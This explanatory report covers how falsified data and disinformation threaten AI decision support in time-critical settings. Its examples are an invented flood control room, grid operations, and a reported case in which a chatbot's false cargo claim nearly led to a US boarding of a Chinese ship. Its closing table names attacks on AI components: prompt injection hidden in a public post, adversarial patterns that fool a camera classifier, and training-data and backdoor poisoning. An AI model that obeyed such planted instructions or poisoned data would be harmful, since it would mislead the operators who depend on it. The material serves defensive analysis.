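# Adversarial data and disinformation as threats to AI decision support in time-critical settings

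## What AI decision support does with its data when time is short

A decision support system is software that processes data and gives assessments, warnings or recommended actions to the person or organisation making the decision. Power companies, emergency services, weather offices and armed forces all run such systems. Machine learning now handles much of the processing, including labelling images, ranking alerts and condensing text. Decision-makers usually see a map, a score or a paragraph rather than the raw data, and in many jobs they have minutes to act on it.

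An opponent can therefore try to change the decision by targeting the data instead of the people or the software. Counter-data is data that an opponent makes or places in order to make a system's output wrong, late or distrusted. (Activists use the word in a different sense, for figures they collect to challenge official statistics.) Disinformation is false or misleading claims that someone spreads on purpose. A fake post about a burst dam, written so that a warning system will pick it up, is both counter-data and disinformation. A falsified pressure reading is counter-data but hardly disinformation, since it is not a claim addressed to anyone. Misinformation is a broader term that also includes honest mistakes.

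### From collection to action

An AI decision-support system first collects data from sensors, cameras, and people who phone or write. A continuing supply of one kind of input, such as gauge readings, ship positions, emergency calls, or web posts, is called a data stream. Designers usually assume that a sensor measures what its owner installed it to measure and that its errors are noise, meaning they are unintentional and do not change in response to the defender's methods. Several attacks break that assumption before any analysis begins. False data injection alters or invents measurements that a system uses to estimate the state of the world. Spoofing sends signals or messages that falsely appear to come from a genuine source, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal. Jamming only drowns out the genuine signal, and operators are more likely to notice a missing signal than a plausible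 false one.

At intake, software receives messages, converts them to a common format, timestamps them and queues them. This works if the message header names the real sender, the item is as recent as it looks, and the queue and staff can handle the volume. An opponent can break the last condition by flooding, which means sending so much data that staff miss the true items or check them too late. Authentication defends against false senders by proving that a message came from the stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Provenance, which is broader, is the record of where an item came from and what anyone has done to it since. Neither makes an item true, because a river gauge sitting in a bucket can still authenticate its wrong readings with a valid cryptographic key.

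Next, a model classifies each item, for example by labeling a patch of pixels as a truck, a call as a report of cardiac arrest, or a post as a mention of rising water. The labels are less reliable when the inputs differ from the examples the model was trained on, or when those examples are false. Poisoning means placing false material in the data a model learns from (training poisoning) or looks up when it answers (retrieval poisoning). Even without an attack, classification discards information. For example, a probability of 0.62 becomes a red icon, and everyone who uses the result afterward works from the icon without seeing the probability.

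Fusion then combines several data streams into one estimate or picture. Suppose two gauges measure the same water level, each with a typical error of σ. Averaging them reduces the typical error to σ/√2, about 29 per cent less, if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so at ρ = 1 the second gauge adds nothing. Independent sources matter because their errors have no common cause, so agreement between them is evidence. Fusion also produces a residual for each measurement, which is the difference between the measurement and the value predicted from the fused estimate. If the estimate is 3.2 metres and one gauge reads 4.0, the residual of 0.8 metres is a reason to check that gauge.

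A language model that combines five documents into one paragraph is also doing data fusion, but there are no stated weights for the documents and therefore no residuals to inspect.

The software uses the fused picture to produce a recommendation, an alert level or a ranked list of options, applying thresholds and costs that somebody set in advance. The recommendation holds if the estimate is about as certain as the software makes it look and the designers anticipated the situation. A person then accepts, changes or rejects it. The design relies on that person to recognise a bad recommendation, though they may trust machine advice too much or too little. Finally, crews, pilots or police carry out the decision, often knowing nothing except the order. Correcting a mistake at this stage depends on someone still being able to call them back.

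### Three systems and their clocks

The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. NATO bought its own version in 2025. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with computer vision for drone video. It puts satellite images, video, radar tracks and written reports on a shared map, where staff pick out possible targets and match them to weapons. Maven has no single fixed deadline, but the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early and heavy user, set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. That would allow 3.6 seconds per decision at one desk, or three minutes with fifty desks working in parallel. The goal is not a measured rate, but it gives an idea of how much checking the planners had in mind for each decision.

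In an electricity grid's control room, the energy management system takes in measurements from substations every few seconds, and a program called a state estimator uses them to compute the voltages and flows across the whole network. Machine learning mostly helps to forecast demand and wind and solar output. When a flow exceeds a limit beyond which outages could cascade, North American Electric Reliability Corporation standards allow operators at most 30 minutes to bring it back within the limit. After the sudden loss of a large generator, they normally have 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand.

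Flood warning has the widest range of lead times. Google's Flood Hub uses a machine-learning model to publish river forecasts up to seven days ahead, which on a large river leaves time for phone calls, site visits and second opinions. A flash flood in a small, steep valley may leave less than an hour. Warnings for both rely on the same kinds of data, but people have time to question less of it before a flash flood.

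### What a deadline changes

The decision deadline is the time after which even a well-founded decision no longer helps. It is the time when the harm arrives minus the time the protective action takes. If water will cover a road at four o'clock and getting everyone out along it takes ninety minutes, the deadline is half past two. The deadline is an estimate, usually based on the same data as the rest of the analysis, so an opponent who can shift the forecast by an hour can rush people into a decision or let them believe they have time to spare.

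When time is short, staff drop checking first, because they can put it off without any visible failure, and then they drop second sources. A satellite image due in four hours is worthless for a decision due in thirty minutes, so they rely on quick sources. Anyone with a phone can contribute to some of the quickest, such as public posts. Mistakes also become harder to repair. An analyst with a week to work can issue a correction, but nobody can undo a missile strike, and residents who evacuated at night for a false alarm may stay home the next time. Organisations therefore benefit from preparing a fallback mode, a simpler way of working for when they can no longer trust the data.

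How much checking is possible in those minutes depends heavily on choices made years earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by Congress's audit agency that oversight is also short of staff. By February 2026, the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions. Such an office probably would not have reviewed intelligence reports itself,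 but it could have had a say in who must review them and how.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to plan an interception. The report was false, and a chatbot had produced its central claim, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

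Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the fullest account of how it happened. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, and commanders treated it like any other report.

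Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. One source said that the report "almost started a war". Officials took a closer look at it only shortly before the operation, found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding.

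All of CNN's sources are anonymous. No evidence has emerged that an opponent was involved, and on the public account the affair was an honest error. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, gave no immediate comment, as AFP noted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also not public which checks the report passed through, or whether the analyst noticed that the chatbot had introduced an error.

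Many outlets carried the story within days, but they all repeat CNN, so if CNN's sources are mistaken, the other reports are too. The letter in which US senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons demanded inspector general investigations also relies on public reports. It refers to a "potential" hallucination, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. The letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. If that is right, the failure occurred at intake, where data that may once have been correct was accepted as current.

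In the ship case, nothing suggests that collection failed, and the manifest intelligence may have been sound. The error arose when the chatbot did classification and fusion in a single step, and an ordinary chatbot answer has no residuals to show that a conclusion fits its inputs poorly. The handling of the finding after that seems worse than the error itself. As Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* observes, the second use of AI gave the finding the form of an official report, which decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Its provenance was no longer visible, since officials had to discover for themselves that a chatbot was behind it. Commanders then started preparations, apparently without a second, independent identification of the cargo. The only safeguard that worked was the interval between sending the aircraft up and putting people on the deck, when the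 operation could still be stopped.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months. With that many users, even a very low rate of undetected errors would produce a large number of them.

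Suppose that someone had wanted the boarding to happen and had forged a manifest or planted a few web pages about the ship's owner. The false material would have entered at collection and followed the same path, through a chatbot's answer and a standard format, to a commander with little time. The officials who looked more closely might not have caught the error. They were able to find that the conclusion about the cargo was wrong, presumably because the underlying material did not support it, whereas false material would have matched the conclusion. Comparing an output with its inputs catches a chatbot's inventions but does not detect false inputs written by an opponent.

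### A flood control room (invented example)

The following town, its river and its control room are invented. It is two o'clock on a November night, after three days of rain. A low-lying quarter with 4,000 residents sits behind an embankment, and one road leads out of it. The control room has these data streams:

- twelve river gauges, each of which sends a water level every five minutes over the same mobile network;
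- six cameras on bridges and along the embankment, with an image classifier that judges whether the water has passed painted marks;
- reports from the public, through emergency calls, a town app and social media posts.

A language model summarizes the public reports every two minutes. A forecasting program combines gauge and camera data to predict the water level for the next three hours, and recommends green, amber or red. The duty officer, who has a hydrologist and two call-takers with her, makes the decision.

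At 02:00, the forecast predicts that the river will overflow the embankment and flood the road at 04:00. Clearing the quarter takes ninety minutes, so the officer has until 02:30 to decide. Each gauge will send six more readings by then. Driving out to inspect the farthest gauge would take forty minutes, which is too long, but calling the lock-keeper upstream would take three. If she orders an evacuation and the river doesn't flood, 4,000 people, some of them frail, will go out into the rain unnecessarily, and fewer will respond to the next warning. If she waits and the forecast is right, they will be trapped in flooded houses with no road out.

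At 02:06 a new summary lists reports from several residents that the embankment has broken near the old mill. The nearest gauge shows a steady water level, and the mill camera shows mostly darkness and rain. These could be five independent reports or one post that four other people copied. The gauge may be stuck, the residents may have mistaken a blocked drain for a breach, or someone may have invented the breach to get people to leave the area tonight.

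## How deliberate false data differs from noise

At 02:06 the duty officer in the invented control room can't tell whether the reported breach is a mistake or a lie. Most fusion software doesn't distinguish between the two because it treats every error as noise, which is often a reasonable assumption. But unlike an opponent's false data, noise affects sensors regardless of how much they matter, its errors partly cancel, its timing isn't chosen, and it doesn't change when somebody installs a filter.

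An opponent chooses which items to corrupt. Suppose two of the control room's twelve gauges monitor the stretch by the old mill. If two gauges fail at random, the chance that they are those two is 1 in 66. An opponent who has seen a map of the network can choose to corrupt those two.

An opponent also coordinates false items so that they appear to confirm each other. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a Naval Postgraduate School study for the CIA, discusses a declassified report by a British deception planner of the Second World War. The planner's rule was that an enemy reacts only to information from one source that at least one other source confirms. Deceivers therefore supplied the confirmation too, through double agents, radio traffic and rumour. Fusion software also treats agreement between sources as evidence, so it can be deceived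 in the same way.

Daniel and colleagues observe that events eventually expose nearly all deceptions, but that a lie only has to be believed until it has achieved its purpose. In the control room, that means until 02:30. The psychological work they cite suggests that time pressure also helps the deceiver, because people with enough time look for evidence against their first idea, while people under severe time pressure look for support for it.

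Finally, an opponent adapts. In February 1942 two German warships passed through the English Channel undetected because German operators had increased their radar jamming so gradually that the British got used to it. The British, too, learned from failure. In 1943 they faked a threat to invade France, but German intelligence dismissed it because Britain seemed to lack the troops. The next year they had 35 to 40 divisions available and invented enough others to double the number. Jacob Simpson, in a 2020 essay for the Australian military site The Forge, expects similar methods to work on software. An opponent who knows what level of activity triggers an alarm can stay just below it, and can slowly shift what a continuously learning system counts as normal. The essay is an opinion piece without experiments, but the second method is the one the Germans used against British radar operators in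 1942.

### A hundred gauges, then ten thousand

A hypothetical example shows why more data reduces noise but doesn't correct for an attack. A hundred gauges measure the same water level, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Their average has a typical error of 10/√100 = 1 cm. If an opponent raises the readings of 20 gauges by 100 cm each, the average rises by 0.2 × 100 = 20 cm.

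The median, the middle value when the readings stand in order, moves much less. Call its shift m. The 20 false readings lie about ten standard deviations above the truth, so practically all of them are above m. Half of the hundred readings must lie below the median, and those 50 must all come from the 80 honest gauges. So m is the point that has 50/80 = 62.5 per cent of honest readings below it. In a normal distribution that point is 0.319 standard deviations above the centre, and 0.319 × 10 cm is about 3.2 cm. In general, if a share ε of the gauges reads far too high, then

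Φ(m/σ) = 0.5 / (1 − ε),

where σ is the standard deviation of an honest gauge and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The number of gauges does not appear in the formula.

| | 100 gauges | 10,000 gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the mean, no attack | 1 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 20% of gauges wrong by 100 cm, each up or down at random: typical error of the mean | 4.6 cm | 0.46 cm |
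| 20% of gauges raised by 100 cm: shift of the mean | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 20% of gauges raised by 100 cm: shift of the median | 3.2 cm | 3.2 cm |

The second and third rows have the same number of bad gauges and the same size of error. They differ only in whether the errors go in the same direction, which determines whether a bigger network helps.

A bigger network can make matters worse by making the wrong answer look precise. If the software estimates uncertainty from the spread of the readings, it calculates a standard error of about 4 cm for the mean of the hundred attacked gauges and about 0.4 cm for the mean of ten thousand. With the larger network, the display would show a band of less than 1 cm either side of a level that is 20 cm too high.

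The median looks good here partly because the opponent was clumsy and chose a 100 cm jump, which stands out on any plot. If the opponent raises the same 20 gauges by only 15 cm, the mean shifts by 3 cm and the median by about 2.5 cm. The median then loses most of its advantage, and the false readings overlap with the genuine ones. Robust estimators such as the median limit the effect of a minority of false sources but don't eliminate it.

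The arithmetic also applies to errors that nobody intended. A faulty software update that adds 100 cm to every reading from one make of gauge produces exactly the same table.

### When the opponent can read the message

Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, gives a sharper version of the contrast. Take a line that carries zeros and ones and flips each of them with probability p. Its capacity, the largest number of message bits per transmitted bit that can get through with an error rate as low as one likes, is 1 − H(p), with

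H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.3, H is about 0.88 and the capacity about 0.12, so a line that flips three bits in ten at random is still usable. The sender and receiver agree on a list of long strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in many places. The sender transmits one of them, and the receiver chooses the codeword closest to what arrived.

Now suppose an opponent sees the codeword and chooses which 30 per cent of the bits to flip. If two codewords differ in 60 per cent of their positions or fewer, the opponent can flip half of the differing bits, leaving a result midway between the two, and the receiver can only guess which was sent. To prevent this, every pair of codewords would have to differ in more than 60 per cent of positions, which is impossible for a long list. In each position, at best half the codewords have a zero and half have a one, so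 two codewords from a long list differ on average in at most barely more than half of their positions. The limit is therefore 2p = ½, where p is the fraction of bits flipped, or 25 per cent. *Generalized List Decoding* (2019) states this result, known as the Plotkin bound, as a theorem: at p = ¼ + ε a code has at most 1 + 1/(4ε) codewords, whatever their length, which is six at 30 per cent. Against this opponent, a million transmitted bits can therefore carry at most one choice out of six, compared with a message of more than 100,000 bits over the random line.

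*On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014) notes that the capacity is zero when an opponent can flip more than 25 per cent of the bits, even if the opponent sees only the bits already sent. Such an opponent can work in two phases, which *Stochastic-Adversarial Channels* (2021) calls "babble and snoop" and then a push. In the first phase, the opponent flips bits at random and watches what the receiver gets. A test of this phase alone would find ordinary noise. In the second, the opponent picks another codeword that fits everything received so far and, wherever the two codewords differ from there on, flips the bit with probability one half. *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) explains that the received string could then have come from either codeword.

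According to *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014), the capacity against an opponent who can't see the message is 1 − H(p), the same as against noise. So when p is 30 per cent, the whole drop in capacity from 0.12 to zero comes from what the opponent knows. This is a reason to keep private which gauges weigh most in a forecast and where the alarm thresholds lie, although an opponent who can see the warnings will infer some of this.

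The 25 per cent limit applies to messages encoded as designed codewords, so it does not carry over to water levels in a river. In the example of the twelve gauges, the median remains reliable until half of the gauges are false. The theorem also assumes that the receiver must name one message. A receiver who may return a short list of candidates can keep the true message on it at 30 per cent, even against an opponent who sees everything. For a control room, two possible pictures, one of them true, may be more useful than a single picture presented with confidence.

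### When the opponent can pass for the sender

The opponent described so far could make only a limited number of flips. In 1960, David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian studied a more general case, the arbitrarily varying channel, whose behaviour may change unpredictably with every symbol. *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (2025) treats this channel as a model of communication under jamming. The sender inputs x, the opponent inputs s, and the receiver gets y with probability W(y|x,s).

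The simplest problematic case is a channel that adds its inputs. The sender and an opponent each transmit 0 or 1, and the receiver gets the sum. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals the sender's bit, but a sum of 1 doesn't, because either party could have sent the 1. If the opponent transmits a complete codeword from the same public list the sender uses, the receiver may identify both codewords and still not know which one the sender chose. Repeating the message doesn't help, because the opponent can repeat its codeword too.

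Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan turned this into an exact condition in 1988. A channel is symmetrizable if the opponent has a rule U(s|x′) for acting out any symbol x′ such that, for all x, x′ and y,

Σₛ W(y|x,s) U(s|x′) = Σₛ W(y|x′,s) U(s|x).

On the left side of the equation, the sender transmits x while the opponent acts out x′, and on the right side they swap inputs. The equation means that the receiver sees the same thing in both cases, as *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (2021) spells out for whole codewords. On the adding line, the opponent's rule is to send x′. Csiszár and Narayan proved that with a fixed, publicly known code, the capacity is positive if and only if no such rule exists. If the opponent has limited power, some symmetrizable channels stay usable. *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* reports that no algorithm can decide for every channel whether such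 a rule exists.

Sender and receiver can counter this by preparing many code lists and sharing a secret random number that decides which one applies. An opponent who imitates a sender then draws from the wrong list most of the time, so the imitation usually fails. *The Arbitrarily Varying Relay Channel* (2018) gives an example where the capacity is zero without shared randomness and can reach half a bit per use with it. But the parties can't create the shared randomness over a line whose own capacity is zero, as *Classical-Quantum Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel* (2013) points out for a quantum version of the problem. They have to agree on it earlier or by another route. The control room's gauges therefore need their authentication keys before the storm.

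Deliberate false data can be as simple as a fake message. According to ProPublica, Israel sent senior Iranian commanders a message in June 2025 that falsely called them to a meeting in a bunker, which Israeli jets then bombed. Anyone who knows what such a summons looks like can forge one, unless the recipients can check it using a secret they share with the real sender.

A secret doesn't help against the gauge in a bucket. The control room also shares no secret with the 4,000 residents, so the software treats anyone who can write a plausible post about the embankment as a valid sender.

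### Confusing people and convincing them

An opponent with access to the data still has to decide what the other side should believe. Daniel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deception. One increases ambiguity by offering several plausible possibilities, so that the target delays or spreads its resources thinly. The other, which they call misleading, reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies mostly increased ambiguity, pretending to threaten Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Germany used misleading deception in 1941, when it passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. War on the Rocks describes an adversary deceived in this second way as "very certain and very wrong". In practice the two kinds overlap. For example, a misleading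 deception becomes an ambiguous one if the target senses something odd and postpones the decision.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has examples of both. The opening strike, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is the best candidate for the misleading kind. A security official told Ynet, in *How Israel pulled off a second surprise against Iran*, that all conduct in the preceding weeks had served to mislead the Iranians. Ministers who knew of the plan had orders not to stock up on food for the command centres. Israeli intelligence believed that Iran expected an attack at night, and it came in the morning. According to a senior Israeli defence official in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, US warplanes stood in southern Israel as a distraction while Israeli jets prepared to take off from a base in the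 north. Mediaite's *Trump’s Pre-Strike Messaging Part of ‘Deception Campaign’ to Lull Iran’s Leader* reports another unnamed Israeli official's claim that President Trump's public statements in the last 24 hours before the strike were part of the plan. Shortly before the attack, a Chinese company that publishes satellite images saw no signs of large-scale activity and suggested that any Israeli strike would probably be independent, and it appears to have been wrong on both points.

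It is unclear how much the deception contributed, because nearly all of this account comes from officials of the side that carried it out, who have every reason to take credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) gives a simpler reason for the morning attack: the leaders had moved their meeting from the evening to the morning. Four weeks later, senior Israeli officials were still amazed that Khamenei and his top aides had met above ground. "Nobody can explain it," one of them said. If the leaders stayed there because they falsely believed they were safe, the deceivers don't seem sure that they planted that belief. A British deception planner of 1944, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, described the same problem by recalling Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust.

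Iran's missile launchers are the clearest case of the ambiguous kind of deception. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, citing the New York Times, describes widespread decoy sites that made the damage hard to measure. By early April, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026), US intelligence thought that about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials said 20 to 25 per cent. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* reports a later US assessment that Iran had kept about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. Decoys can't account for all of that spread, because the two countries apparently counted by different criteria and Iranian crews dug out bombed tunnels within hours. But this kind of deception aims to make estimates that uncertain, and it matters little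 to Iran how much of the confusion its enemies caused themselves. The United States appears to use decoys too. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage found in Iran as the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using air-launched decoys there.

When deception increases ambiguity, the operator of a decision support system sees large residuals, conflicting reports and an estimate that won't settle. When misleading deception works, the operator sees small residuals and sources in agreement, just as with good data. A rule to wait if the sources disagree protects against neither, because successful misleading deception doesn't trigger it and waiting out the ambiguity causes the delay the opponent wants. US Army doctrine, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists delay and "operational paralysis"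 among the intended effects of increasing ambiguity. Twenty minutes of confusion about the embankment would be enough to miss the 02:30 decision deadline.

### Signs of intent and their innocent look-alikes

Four patterns in the data suggest that someone is causing the errors deliberately: the errors agree across sources, favour one party, cluster before decisions, or change after a countermeasure. Each pattern can also have innocent causes, so none is proof on its own. The examples in the table are invented.

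| Pattern | Stale records | Shared faulty supplier | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors agree across sources | Three maps copy the same old survey | One bad update raises every gauge of one make | One classifier misreads rain on all six cameras |
| Errors favour one party | The register omits new homes, which suits whoever would pay to protect them | The bad gauges all stand on one bank, so the other bank gets fewer sandbags | The model ranks reports higher if they are in the language it knows best |
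| Errors cluster before decisions | Staff open the old file only when a decision is due | The storm that forces the decision also overloads the shared network | The river reaches levels that the training data never contained |
| Errors change after a countermeasure | A correction replaces one outdated record with another | The supplier's repair introduces a new fault | Retraining moves the mistakes to other cases |

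Agreement is the easiest of the four to investigate. The operator looks for whatever the wrong items have in common, such as a manufacturer, a software version or an original text. If only one make of gauge is wrong, a manufacturer's fault is more likely than deliberate falsification. If gauges of three makes, a camera and a dozen callers all err in the same direction, an innocent explanation would require several separate faults to have occurred at once.

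The fact that someone benefits from an error is weak evidence that it was deliberate, because almost every error benefits someone. According to Just Security, NATO pilots in the 1999 Kosovo war believed that they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks. A team on the ground later confirmed 93 hits but only 26 tanks completely destroyed. The inflated count made NATO look more effective, and it also suited the Serbian army, which had put out decoys and still had most of its tanks. Deception and honest over-counting both raised the count, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. The test improves if the analyst writes down who would gain, and from which direction of error, before looking at the data, and then counts the errors in the other direction as well.

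Errors that cluster before decisions can look deliberate, and this pattern is most misleading in emergencies, because a flood both breaks gauges and forces decisions. The fair comparison is with errors during storms of similar strength in which nobody had anything to decide. Staff who check the data only before big decisions will also find errors only then.

The best sign of deliberate false data is that it changes in response to a countermeasure, which noise doesn't do. However, the countermeasure itself can make noise look like a response. Suppose the control room starts to reject every gauge reading that differs from its neighbours by more than 30 cm. All the errors that get through are then smaller than 30 cm, which looks as if somebody has learned the limit, when the filter has only removed the larger errors. Real adaptation would show as more errors just under 30 cm than there were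 before. A stronger test is to apply different limits to randomly chosen gauges without announcing them. If the errors creep up to each gauge's own limit, somebody is probing. This test takes weeks, so it can't help with a decision due the same night.

When attacks are rare, even a good sign of one can be weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one serious data problem in a hundred is an attack, and that a pattern appears in 80 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of innocent faults. When the pattern appears, the odds of an attack are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5 per cent. A second pattern of the same strength would raise it to 39 per cent if the two were independent, but usually they aren't. A bad batch of gauges on one bank can produce false readings that agree with each other and benefit someone, so an analyst who treats these as independent signs counts the same fault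 twice.

Experienced people do not reliably do better. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten "windfalls", cases in which valuable secrets seemed to fall into an enemy's hands by luck. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients believed all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine leaks as too good to be true. They judged only one case in ten correctly, where guessing would average five, although the sample is small and historians tend to remember striking cases. According to the summary on the Naval Postgraduate School's page for Richards Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach*, better intelligence collection and heightened alertness are often not enough to counter deception.

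Seeing intent where there is none, or misreading it, can do as much harm as missing it. Iran's leaders had accurate warnings before Israel attacked in June 2025. JNS's *The fatal misstep that cost Iran's leadership dearly*, citing the New York Times, reports that they took the warnings for Israeli propaganda meant to extract concessions in the nuclear talks, and that senior commanders stayed at home instead of going to safe houses.

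The officer in the control room faces a small version of that choice. The reports of a breach agree with one another and arrived 24 minutes before her deadline, which fits two of the four patterns. A single copied post would explain the agreement, and a night of heavy rain would explain the timing. She doesn't need to establish whether anyone meant harm, and there isn't time to do so by 02:30, but she can find out by then whether anyone reporting the breach has seen it.

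## Listing the inputs and checking where they come from

An input inventory lists every data stream that a decision depends on and notes how an opponent could falsify each one. The duty officer in the invented control room needs to know who could have sent the reports of a broken embankment before she can judge them. She can't work that out before 02:30, but her colleagues could have worked out most of it months earlier by asking questions and recording the answers in a spreadsheet.

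The list of inputs is more complete if staff start from the decision and work backwards. An inventory that starts from the equipment register will include the gauges and cameras, but will probably leave out the file that holds the embankment's height, the pictures used to train the image classifier and the clock that timestamps the readings. Staff rarely think of these as data, but an error in any of them can change the recommendation.

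### Five entries for each data stream

Each stream needs a note of everyone who can change what arrives, with or without permission. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists what an attacker may control: the training data, the model, the source code, the data the model processes in use and the documents it looks up. This list works as a checklist, though some attackers control none of these and can only send the model queries. For example, the firm that maintains a forecasting program can change its code, and anyone with a phone can change the input to a program that reads public posts.

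The next entry is how hard it is to falsify the stream by the easiest route, which is often not technical. Difficulty includes the money needed and the risk of getting caught. Rough bands such as "free", "hundreds of euros" and "needs an insider" are enough, because the aim is to rank the streams.

How soon a falsehood takes effect determines when to check for it. A false post reaches the control room's summary within two minutes, so staff can catch it only by checking on the night. A mislabelled training image may take months to do any harm, and nobody can search a training set between 02:00 and 02:30, so staff should check the training data during the dry season.

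The next entry lists the other inputs that share a source with the stream, such as a network, manufacturer, map or original text. The last entry is the strongest action the stream can trigger without agreement from any other stream.

Together the entries give a rough price for forcing a decision. Call a group of suppliers sufficient if false data from all of them would produce the recommendation that the opponent wants, and let cⱼ be the cost of corrupting supplier j. The price is then

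C = min over all sufficient groups G of Σ cⱼ, summed over the suppliers j in G.

Suppose, with invented figures, that tampering with one gauge costs an attacker €300 in time, tools and risk, and that false readings from seven of the twelve gauges turn the display red. Attacking the gauges one by one then costs €2,100. But if all twelve send their readings through one gateway, and a stolen login to the gateway costs €800, the attacker can turn the display red for €800, and better locks on the gauge boxes wouldn't raise that cost. A list that counted the gauges as twelve separate sources wouldn't show that they all depend on the gateway.

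### The control room's inventory (invented example)

| Data stream | Who can write to it | Cheapest falsification | Takes effect | Shares a supplier with | Can trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve river gauges | Maintenance firm, network operator, anyone who reaches a box | Hundreds of euros for one gauge, one stolen login for all | Within 5 minutes | Town app and most emergency calls (mobile network) | Red recommendation |
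| Six cameras | Town staff, anyone with a ladder | Tens of euros, to cover a lens or repaint a mark | Within minutes | One another (same maker, same classifier) | Amber recommendation |
| Emergency calls | Anyone with a phone | Almost free, but a hoax call is a crime and leaves a number | Within 2 minutes | Gauges and town app (mobile network) | The officer's own decision |
| Town app | Anyone who registers | An hour's work for a few accounts | Within 2 minutes | Gauges and emergency calls (mobile network) | The officer's own decision |
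| Social media posts | Anyone | Free | Within 2 minutes | All public reports (one language model) | The officer's own decision |
| Language model for summaries | Its outside supplier | An insider or a break-in at the supplier | After the next update | All public reports | The officer's own decision |
| Classifier's training images | Unknown, because nobody kept a record | Unknown | Months later | All six cameras | Amber recommendation |
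| Embankment heights | Two engineers, anyone with access to the shared drive | One stolen password | At the next forecast | Every forecast | Any recommendation |

Falsifying a public post costs nothing, and the post can take effect within two minutes. Public posts don't enter the forecast, so they can't turn the display red, but they do appear in the summary shown to the only person who can order an evacuation.

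The row for embankment heights is easier to overlook. Suppose the river is rising by 15 cm an hour and somebody has raised the recorded height of the embankment by 30 cm. The program would predict flooding at 06:00 instead of 04:00, and the officer would believe she could wait until 04:30. Checking the gauges would not reveal the change, because all twelve would be accurate, with small residuals.

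An entry of "unknown" is also useful, because the town then knows to ask the classifier's supplier where the training images came from. If nobody can say, the town should use the cameras to support a decision but not to start one.

### Attack classes and aims

An opponent may try to deny the operators any usable output, delay it, mislead them, or destroy their trust so that they ignore the output even when it is right. NIST sorts attacks by the property they violate. An availability breakdown stops people from getting timely and reliable service, which covers denial and delay. An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, which covers misleading. NIST's other two categories are privacy compromise and, for generative models, misuse.

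The following invented attacks on the control room show how far the classes fit.

| What the opponent does | Nearest class in the taxonomy | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Alters gauge readings at the shared gateway | None, since the model handles the false input correctly | Mislead |
| Jams the mobile network | None, since this is a conventional electronic attack | Deny |
| Paints a pattern that the camera classifier misreads and a person wouldn't | Evasion | Mislead |
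| Sends thousands of reports through the town app | Availability breakdown, though the staff are the bottleneck | Delay |
| Hides instructions to the language model in a post | Indirect prompt injection | Mislead, delay or deny |
| Posts an invented breach in plain words | None, unless the system stores the post and looks it up later (knowledge base poisoning) | Mislead |
| Mislabels training images | Data poisoning, or backdoor poisoning if a later trigger activates the error | Mislead |
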